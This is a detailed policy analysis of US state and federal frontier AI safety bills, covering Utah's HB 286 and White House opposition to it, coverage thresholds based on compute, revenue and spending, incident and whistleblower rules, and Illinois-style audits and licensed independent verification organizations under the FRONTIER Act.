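A House committee unanimously supported HB 286, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). But the White House opposed it in a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with the states, wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It gave no legal argument and proposed no amendment. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

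Within days of the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" HB 286, which in the Utah House means setting a bill aside on the floor calendar until a member moves to take it up again. The House never held a final vote. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation.

The sequence of events and the Speaker's response make White House opposition by far the most likely cause of the bill's failure, although the White House had no formal power over the bill and unanimous support in committee does not guarantee a majority on the floor. Utah's Republican leaders were willing to regulate AI in other ways, since bills on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships advanced in the same session. The administration's pressure probably works best on legislators of its own party, since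 it also opposed state regulation of AI developers in Illinois, where a Democratic governor signed SB 315 anyway.

The memo also raised the question of what the administration had promised. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) noted that an executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws had hinted at an exemption for those on child safety. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of going back on a compromise with Republican states. The accusation is only partly fair, because half of HB 286 concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which no exemption for child safety would cover. But if the White House objected only to that half, it could have asked Utah to drop it. Instead, it called the bill unfixable, which ruled out a version that kept only the child protection plan.

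### Deadlines, penalties and whistleblowers

The four most fully documented proposals differ most in what happens after something has gone wrong.

| | Michigan HB 4668 | Massachusetts, Senate text | Utah HB 286 | Minnesota HF 4532 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | Set by the developer, if at all | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
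| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties for large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| Who may sue, besides the state | Employees, over retaliation | Employees | Employees, over retaliation | Anyone a violation harms |

Utah's 15-day deadline also applied to incidents in which a chatbot harmed a child. The bill capped penalties at the same amounts as in Illinois and reserved the money for enforcement, including expert witnesses and technical advisers. The money would have helped a small attorney general's office facing some of the largest companies in the world, but only after it had won or settled a case. Minnesota's caps were ten times as high, and its bill would have let private parties sue developers for damages even when the attorney general did not act.

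The Michigan and Utah bills both protected employees who reported dangers and required an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, as Illinois does. Michigan's definition of an employee was broad and included contractors and even unpaid advisers who work on critical risks, but its remedies were weak. An employee who suffered retaliation had 90 days to sue and had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they had been about to make a report. A company that broke the whistleblower rules faced a fine of at most $500, a negligible amount for a developer spending $100 million a year on computing.

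Utah's bill gave an employee up to four years to sue, or two years after learning the relevant facts, and the employee only had to show that retaliation was more likely than not. A court could order the company to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages. The company could recover its legal fees if the suit had no reasonable basis or the employee had knowingly or recklessly reported something false. The 2026 bill was much stronger on this point than the supposedly stricter 2025 bill.

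### Do only modest bills pass?

CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, concluded that the most heavily regulatory state bills had "failed to gain traction", while more modest ones had become law. The first half of that claim is correct, since no state has enacted a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 1047 was vetoed, and the Minnesota bill never left committee.

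Modest bills have failed as well. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) described Utah's HB 286 as modest. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, made the same case, pointing out that the bill created no new agency, did not dictate technical design and gave the public no right to sue. Massachusetts' S 2630, which CSIS counted among the lightest bills, has not become law either.

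In two states, the stricter text advanced further than the moderate one. Illinois legislators let SB 3312, the bill closest to California's law, fail and passed SB 315, which added a yearly audit. A month after the CSIS analysis ended, the Massachusetts Senate turned a copy of the California law into the most demanding proposal still pending. Starting from a moderate text seems to help a bill, since both states built on California's law, but legislators could add requirements without losing their majority.

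Party control explains the outcomes somewhat better than the strictness of the bills does. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states that enacted a framework mandate, and no such bill passed in a Republican-led state. Republican legislatures don't reject all severe AI laws, however. In the same year that HB 1898 failed, Tennessee enacted SB 1493, which Engine says makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Frontier developers and the White House had a more direct interest in the framework bills. With only three successes and a handful of failures, it is impossible to separate the effects of party, industry support and White House pressure. Massachusetts is the closest thing to a test, because Democrats also control the government there but the leading companies disagree.

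Lisinski (2026) reported in *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest* that lawmakers there still could not say in early December whether every unfinished bill would reach the governor. If the package fails, supporters of the AI rules will have to file a new bill in the term that begins on 6 January 2027. Utah's leaders have promised to study HB 286 further but have not promised a new bill. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to examine whether the state could set up a system of independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess AI systems against best-practice standards.

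## Which developers would the US bills cover?

Most of the US bills would require a safety framework from only a few companies. Except for Michigan's, the bills cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and use revenue or spending to decide which of them have heavier duties. The choice of test matters most for unusual companies, such as a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing or a firm that adapts another developer's model.

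Besides training compute, lawmakers can use four tests to decide which developers to cover. One is the cost of compute, meaning what a developer would pay to rent the machines for training. Two others, revenue and development spending, describe the company rather than the model. The fourth is official designation, in which an authority names the models or developers it considers dangerous enough, without needing a formula.

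### How to estimate training compute

A developer can count operations from its own records. Anybody else has to estimate them, usually with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

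Training a model with 400 billion active parameters (4×10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4×10^13) takes 6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^13 = 9.6×10^25 operations under the formula, 4 per cent below the usual American threshold of 10^26. Developers normally follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If each token in this second stage takes eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it, the model would reach the threshold after another 4×10^24 operations, or about 1.25 trillion tokens. That is 3 per cent of the number of tokens in the first stage.

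The Illinois and Massachusetts texts and both House texts count this later training. A developer could therefore release a model just below the threshold and come under the law with an update. The definitions do not say whether to include computing used to produce artificial training data or for abandoned trial runs. A company close to the threshold therefore has some room to choose its answer, and outsiders would struggle to contradict it because their estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Large developers do not have to give a compute figure in the disclosure statement that the Illinois General Assembly requires from them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's first recommendation to developers, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is to determine whether they qualify.

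### The rule in each text

| Text | Which developers it covers | Which of them need a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | As in Illinois | As in Illinois |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Those with one model whose compute cost at least $5 million, and models whose compute cost at least $100 million in total over the past 12 months | All of them |
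| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations | "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act also has a third tier of "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same 36 months. They would need a licensed outside assessor as well as a framework.

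Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

Unlike the others, Michigan's bill would measure computing in dollars, using US cloud prices at the time the developer used it. A company that owns its chips or trains abroad could not avoid coverage by showing that its own costs were lower. But as computing gets cheaper, developers could train larger models without being covered. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 operations, somewhat less than the threshold in the other texts. If the rent fell by half, the same sum would buy 1.4×10^26.

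The $5 million condition in Michigan's rule excludes almost no developer that meets the $100 million condition. CSIS suggests that the drafters were thinking of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly cost about $6 million. But a developer must also have spent $100 million on models in a year to be covered, and one that has done so will nearly always have spent $5 million on a single model. The exception would be a developer that trained more than twenty models, each costing less than $5 million.

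Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sponsored both federal texts. They released a draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft sorted developers above the compute threshold by revenue alone. The sponsors then turned its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill drops the revenue condition for basic coverage and adds spending to the test for the higher tiers.

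The new test counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. It applies on the first day of every month and covers the previous 36 months. Under the state texts, by contrast, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in the spring does not become a large developer until the following January.

The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold appears to contain a misprint. The text that the sponsors released defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the correct figure, 10²⁶, so the intention is clear, and a court would be unlikely to hold a developer to the literal reading. Congress should still correct the number before a vote, since every duty in the bill depends on it. It should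 also fix some cross-references, which cite lettered subsections of the definitions although those subsections are numbered.

### Four invented developers

The differences between the rules are easier to see with examples. None of these four companies exists.

| | Market leader | Rich laboratory | Distiller | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in its largest model | 5×10^26 | 2×10^26 | 4×10^24 | 3×10^26 by the original developer, plus 10^24 of its own |
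| Cost of its own model compute, past 12 months | $1 billion | $300 million | $40 million | $1.5 million |
| Revenue, previous calendar year | $20 billion | None | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Revenue, past 36 months | $40 billion | None | $400 million | $6 billion |
| AI development spending, past 36 months | $30 billion | $3 billion | $150 million | $100 million |

The distiller trains small, cheap models to imitate the answers of a larger one. The fine-tuner is an established software company that downloads a powerful open model and gives it some extra training for its customers. In the results below, "reports only" means a developer would have to produce transparency and incident reports but not a framework.

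| | Market leader | Rich laboratory | Distiller | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework | Reports only | Nothing | Unclear; framework if the act applies |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Framework | Reports only | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Framework | Framework | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| House draft, June 2026 | Framework | Nothing | Nothing | Unclear; framework if the act applies |
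| FRONTIER Act | Framework and licensed assessor | Reports only | Nothing | Unclear; reports only if the act applies |

All five rules cover the market leader, but they differ on the rich laboratory. It has trained a model twice as large as the threshold and spent $3 billion, yet it would have no obligations under the June draft because it has no revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to file reports, but it would not need a framework however much it spent, because the bill's "large" tier requires revenue as well as spending. It would soon qualify once it began to sell something, since the revenue requirement is $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year. Until then, only Michigan's rule would require it to write down how it handles catastrophic risk. This gap matters because a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself may still have the weights stolen or lose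 control of the model.

A developer's ownership could affect whether it is covered, because all the texts with a revenue test add the revenue of its affiliates. Illinois counts companies under direct or indirect control. The two House texts define an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out the simplest case, a laboratory that a rich parent company owns directly. This is presumably unintended, and adding the word "directly" would fix it.

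The distiller falls outside every rule, including Michigan's. On any natural reading, the larger model's training does not count towards the distiller's total, because the distiller copied only that model's answers. New York's legislators tried to close this gap. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. The legislators removed that clause before the act became law. CSIS also saw a weakness in the clause, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

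Whether the fine-tuner is covered depends on whose operations count. In Illinois, a model's total includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". By that count the adapted model is above 10^26, and the software company might be a person who "trains" it. With $2 billion in revenue, the company would then need a framework and a yearly audit for a model that it barely changed. The Massachusetts Legislature kept wording from California under which the person itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing. This suggests that the company is not covered, although the clause about the original run makes that less certain in Massachusetts too. The FRONTIER Act leaves the same question open, but the consequences would be smaller because a company that has spent only $100 million on AI development cannot reach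 the "large" tier.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, addressed this problem explicitly. According to CSIS, it covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million. Our invented company would have fallen far short of both thresholds. Illinois could resolve this with a similar rule.

The state and federal tests also treat less extreme companies differently. A young laboratory with $400 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in recent spending would need a framework under the FRONTIER Act but not in Illinois. A retailer with $600 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a single model above the threshold would need one in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. The federal test seems better aimed, because spending shows how seriously a company is working on advanced AI, whereas revenue may come from unrelated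 business.

### How many models are above the threshold?

According to CSIS, the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations in May 2026 were Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that rules like California's would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That inference is doubtful, because a model missing from Epoch's list may still have exceeded 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Mythos, for instance, is not on the list, although its abilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release.

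Crowell & Moring counts only a handful of models above the threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since one developer can train many models. Each company writes one framework, however many models it has.

CSIS points out that a fixed threshold could become too low or too high. Models just above 10^26 operations might run for months without a serious incident, which would suggest that the real frontier had moved to 10^27 or beyond. Or more efficient methods might give smaller models frontier abilities. For example, if the training compute needed for a given ability fell by 90%, a developer could match a model just above the threshold with about 10^25 operations, and none of the four texts with a compute threshold would apply.

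### Who could change the thresholds?

In Illinois and Massachusetts, only the legislature could change the numbers. The Illinois emergency management agency may use its yearly report to recommend changes. Under S 2630, the Massachusetts attorney general would have to review the definitions every year and send the legislature recommendations. Michigan's bill has no review procedure.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not reduce them. The official must consider whether an increase is warranted at least every two years. The official must also choose the level that best captures the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms make smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to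 lower the compute threshold, but the official would have no power to do so.

The restriction would prevent an official from lowering the threshold halfway through a training run, after a company has planned its spending around it. Congress also may not want to let an agency extend its own authority. But even if reductions were allowed, the bill's other limits would address part of this concern, because any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

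Other federal texts have divided this power differently. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but it would have taken effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. President Trump's executive order on testing frontier models sets no compute figure and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. That comes close to official designation, although the testing is voluntary.

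None of the five texts in the table lets an official designate a smaller model, as the EU's AI Office can. California considered a weaker version of this power for SB 53. A draft clause required a report to the legislature, with a proposal, if the attorney general found that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have required a new law. The final act omits the clause, but CSIS suggests that Michigan might adopt it in place of the $5 million test.

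### Compute, company or capability?

The best argument for a compute test is that it is practical. Under S 2630, the attorney general is to favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A compute test is simple and can be applied early, because developers plan the size of a training run in advance and can get a good estimate of its compute with one multiplication. It is less easy for outsiders to verify, but a large run leaves traces in chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. The test also spares nearly all universities and startups the work of finding out whether the law applies to them.

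Supporters of a compute test can answer Newsom's objection about small, specialised models by saying that the threshold identifies the developers likely to meet a new danger first, without certifying smaller models as safe. Everyone else can then learn of the danger from those developers' published frameworks. This answer is reasonable for general models, as long as cheaper imitations take some time to appear, but it fails for specialised ones. The four texts with a compute threshold apply only to foundation models, which they define as general in output and adaptable to many tasks. A model built solely to design proteins would fall outside them even if it used 10^27 operations, so lowering the threshold would not meet Newsom's objection about specialised models.

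The case for a company-based test is that the danger lies in an organisation as much as in any one model. Security, staff conduct and the internal use of unreleased systems depend on how the company works. Efficiency gains are also less likely to reduce a company's spending than the compute needed to train a model, since a laboratory that learns to train a model for half the price will probably spend the savings on the next one. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, said that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". But size is an uncertain guide to danger, and a test of size alone would cover large companies with harmless models. All five texts therefore combine a size test with a condition about the models.

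A capability test would measure what matters, which is whether a model can help to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It would cover developers of dangerous models that are distilled or specialised. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and by then a thief could already steal its weights. Developers would also have a reason to test badly, because a developer whose model showed no dangerous ability would be exempt from the law.

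Lawmakers have so far used a model's capabilities to decide what a company must do once the law applies to it. The amendment printed by the Massachusetts Senate (2026) would make large developers report on internal models whose abilities "materially exceed" those of the models they have released. Michigan's bill lets a developer explain in its protocol how it excludes models that pose only a limited critical risk. This order makes sense, since compute or spending is an easy way to identify the few companies that need to run expensive tests. But it does not help with a developer below the thresholds whose model turns out to be dangerous. A narrow power to designate developers would help, but small companies could no longer be sure from their compute or spending alone that the law left them out.

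## Would an outside auditor check the company?

Illinois is the only state whose law makes a frontier developer hire an outside auditor to check its conduct. From 2028, the auditor will judge whether the developer has obeyed the law's rules on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. This compliance audit is different from an adequacy assessment, which is an assessment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, would require the largest companies to have both.

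A developer can pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy assessment. Suppose its framework requires only one test of whether a new model could help with biological weapons, a set of 200 multiple-choice virology questions that the model answers once before release. If the model gets at least 90 per cent right, the developer adds special safeguards. A new model scores 84 per cent, so a manager signs the form and the company releases it without them. A compliance auditor checks the test log and the signature and finds nothing wrong. An adequacy assessor gives the model a search tool and several attempts, and finds that it can correct a beginner's laboratory mistakes. The questions did not test for this ability, so the release was dangerous even though the company followed its framework.

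Conversely, a developer that promises ten demanding tests and runs nine has broken its framework, though it may be much safer than the company with the quiz. Compliance audits alone therefore give developers a reason to promise little.

Legislators in California and New York removed audit duties from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before enactment. The Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers in those two states only have to describe how they use third parties, and neither the Massachusetts bill S 2630 nor Utah's HB 286 went further. These descriptions let readers compare companies but give the third parties no right to see anything. A developer can comply by paying for one narrow test and describing it truthfully.

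### What an Illinois auditor will check

Each large developer in Illinois will choose its own auditor, and there is no licence or official register for auditors. The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The state's first framework bill, HB 3506, called for a "reputable third-party auditor", according to its official synopsis.

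The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing, where such standards exist. The equivalent clause of the FRONTIER Act replaces "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", perhaps because its drafters doubted that AI had settled standards yet.

The audit clause covers only Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as a check on compliance with the whole act. Section 10 deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. Incident deadlines and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. The auditor will examine how the company handles incidents only to the extent that its framework describes the process. The framework must also describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards.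 The auditor can confirm that this review took place but has no mandate to judge whether its conclusion was correct.

Auditors will have access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The clause does not mention staff or computer systems, so a company might refuse interviews or a live demonstration. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

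The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result. The act does not require the developer to change auditors after some years, and it does not expressly stop an auditor from selling other services to the developer. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on it.

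The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. This assessment may be the most useful part, because it could show that nobody is in charge of the framework even if the framework is so vague that the company easily complies with it.

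Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The two offices also have a right to see the report on request, but only "with redactions". The act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from the freedom of information law, so the legislature apparently expected the state to obtain some, for example during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

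The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the duty to have a framework. An auditor who started that day would have no period of compliance to examine, and the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before then. A bad report is not itself a violation. The attorney general would still have to sue over the underlying conduct, and could use the report as a lead or as evidence.

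Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the act a move from transparency to verification. That description is fair when it comes to whether companies keep their promises.

Michigan's HB 4668 would also require a yearly audit, and its firmer protocols and repeatable test records would give the auditor more to check. The Massachusetts Senate's text comes closer than any other state text to having outsiders assess whether a company's safety measures are adequate, because they would regularly evaluate the models themselves.

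| Text | Which developers | What the outsider judges | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Massachusetts S 2630, Utah HB 286 | Large | No outside check required; the developer describes its use of third parties | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large | Compliance with the act's framework section | Yearly |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Large | Compliance with the developer's protocol | Yearly |
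| Massachusetts, Senate text | Large | Compliance, and separately the models | Yearly for compliance; at least every 120 days for the models |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Large | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Very large | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | At least every six months |

### The FRONTIER Act's audit and assessment

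The federal compliance audit follows the Illinois clause almost word for word. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the auditor wider access, to "personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary", so an auditor could question engineers and inspect how the company guards its model weights. It also requires developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact. The federal audit is narrower in scope than the Illinois one because it tests only compliance with the framework and leaves out the transparency reports.

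Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge the company's framework, its governance, and how it monitors risks and responds to those it finds. It would also cover models that the company uses only internally. The June discussion draft already defined IVOs and the standard they would apply, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

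The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no official chance to negotiate over a draft the government had not seen. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven days after that to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted version and send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. Officials who think a redaction goes too far could have the Under Secretary review it.

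If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a model had developed a new ability, it would have seven days to file a supplement. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier result.

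A developer that refused access or failed to hire an IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The section sets no penalty for failing the assessment or declining to make the corrections. The Under Secretary's rules might add one, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears next to "loss of license" and may refer only to the IVOs. As the bill stands, a negative assessment would put pressure on a developer mainly through publicity, unless the danger was imminent.

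The assessments could also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would have a year to engage an IVO, starting when the first one with room for a client was licensed, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. Even if that first licence were granted the day the rules came out, about 18 months could pass between enactment and the first engagement.

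### Getting and losing a licence

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown that it was independent of the AI industry. Rules still to be written would require IVOs to report their funding sources and examine their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest.

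The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that:

- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work
- a change compromised its independence from the industry
- models it had verified fell short of the required standard
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- it had failed in its other duties under the bill

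As an exception to the rule on models that fall short, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the weakness, recommended adequate corrections and could show that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. This gives assessors a good reason to report weaknesses, but it may also tempt them to report every conceivable one, since an unnecessary warning would do them little harm and an omission could end their business. The important warnings would then be hard to find.

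Losing its licence would be nearly the only penalty an IVO faced for poor work. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and anyone who lost only property could not sue. Without immunity, a small assessor could hardly accept the work, because one catastrophe of the kind the bill describes would bankrupt it. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance, would have kept some financial pressure on careless assessors.

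Fathom, which advocates this model, praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard without writing a particular testing method into law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The licence rules support that claim, but the immunity weakens it. Competition among verifiers rewards either better methods or leniency, depending on whether clients want a credible report or an easy one.

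Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The rules described here are from the July text.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The House text defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, the assessor compares expected values. If B is the expected benefit, L the loss from a catastrophe and p its probability, the model passes when

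B > p × L

A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a possible catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion would pass if the probability of the catastrophe were below 2 per cent. An assessor who estimated 1 per cent would approve it and one who estimated 3 per cent would not, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the disagreement.

The test also allows more danger from more useful models. If the expected benefits rose to $100 billion, the same calculation would allow a probability of nearly 10 per cent. The test doesn't necessarily require safeguards that are obviously worth having, either. Suppose the probability for the first model is 1 per cent and a $10 million safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but the model already passes without it. The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to value deaths,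 although the company and its customers may receive most of the gain while the public bears the risk.

One argument for counting benefits is that almost any powerful model carries some risk, so a rule that ignored benefits would need another way to decide how much risk is too much. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and an assessor should be able to take that into account. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to require developers to adopt every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. The bill would be stronger if it included that requirement itself.

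### Are there enough auditors?

Few good figures exist on how many organisations could do this work. Ziosi and colleagues, who support outside verification, wrote in November 2026 that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

The House text reflects the same doubt. It ties the start of the assessments to the first available IVO and orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on the IVO market. The office would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand and look for barriers to entry and threats to their independence.

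If six companies counted as very large developers, they would need at least twelve assessment reports a year, which two or three capable organisations might manage. Covering the range of expertise would be harder. One assessment could require specialists in virology, cybersecurity, machine learning and corporate governance, some of whom would need to work with secret information. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of the work if it remains responsible for the whole, so it would not need to employ all these specialists.

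Many of the people with the skills to assess frontier models work for the developers or may soon do so. Of the 18 writers and advisers credited in the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field and imply nothing improper about the work, but they make it hard for an assessor to recruit people who understand frontier models and still stay independent of the industry, as the House bill requires. A waiting period before staff assess a former employer, or join a company they have assessed, would reduce the problem but leave fewer people to recruit.

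### The objections and the replies

The lack of settled standards is a bigger problem for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits. An auditor does not need a theory of what makes an AI model safe to check whether a company ran a test it had promised. TechNet's complaint about "highly subjective determinations" is therefore a weak objection to the Illinois audits, relevant mostly where a framework is vague, but a strong one to assessments by an IVO, which has to predict rare events. Supporters can reply that standards develop through practice, and that the licensing system would let several methods compete in the meantime. Both points are reasonable, but early assessments will rely heavily on judgement, and officials should not treat a favourable one as proof of safety.

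Neither Illinois nor the federal audit clause removes the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. Both ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract after a harsh report. The developer also chooses its own IVO. Publication helps, because a lenient auditor risks its reputation, and so does sending reports directly to the government. A stronger remedy would be to have an official assign the assessors and collect the fees from developers, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. However, the official would need to match assessors' skills to the models, and could misuse the power to punish a company.

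An auditor with a conflict of interest may still be better than none. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project complained that without audits AI companies "grade their own homework", according to the blog AnIntent. An outsider who must sign a report has something to lose by signing a false one, and some companies will correct a problem just because they expect someone to check.

Any outsider with access to a developer's systems could leak information. AI companies worry most about theft of their model weights, which an auditor rarely needs to take off the premises, so on-site inspection should address much of the risk. The restrictions can also weaken an audit, because an auditor who cannot take notes may miss a pattern across hundreds of documents. The House text handles this better for IVOs, since it requires restrictions to be "narrowly tailored" and makes the IVO describe any material limit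 on its access in the report. But it allows those restrictions only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It omits cybersecurity and national security, apparently by oversight, since the compliance audit clause includes both.

Outside auditors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An engineer who knows a test result is misleading might hesitate to tell an assessor hired by their employer. Illinois protects employees who report violations to the state or to certain people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not mention the auditor.

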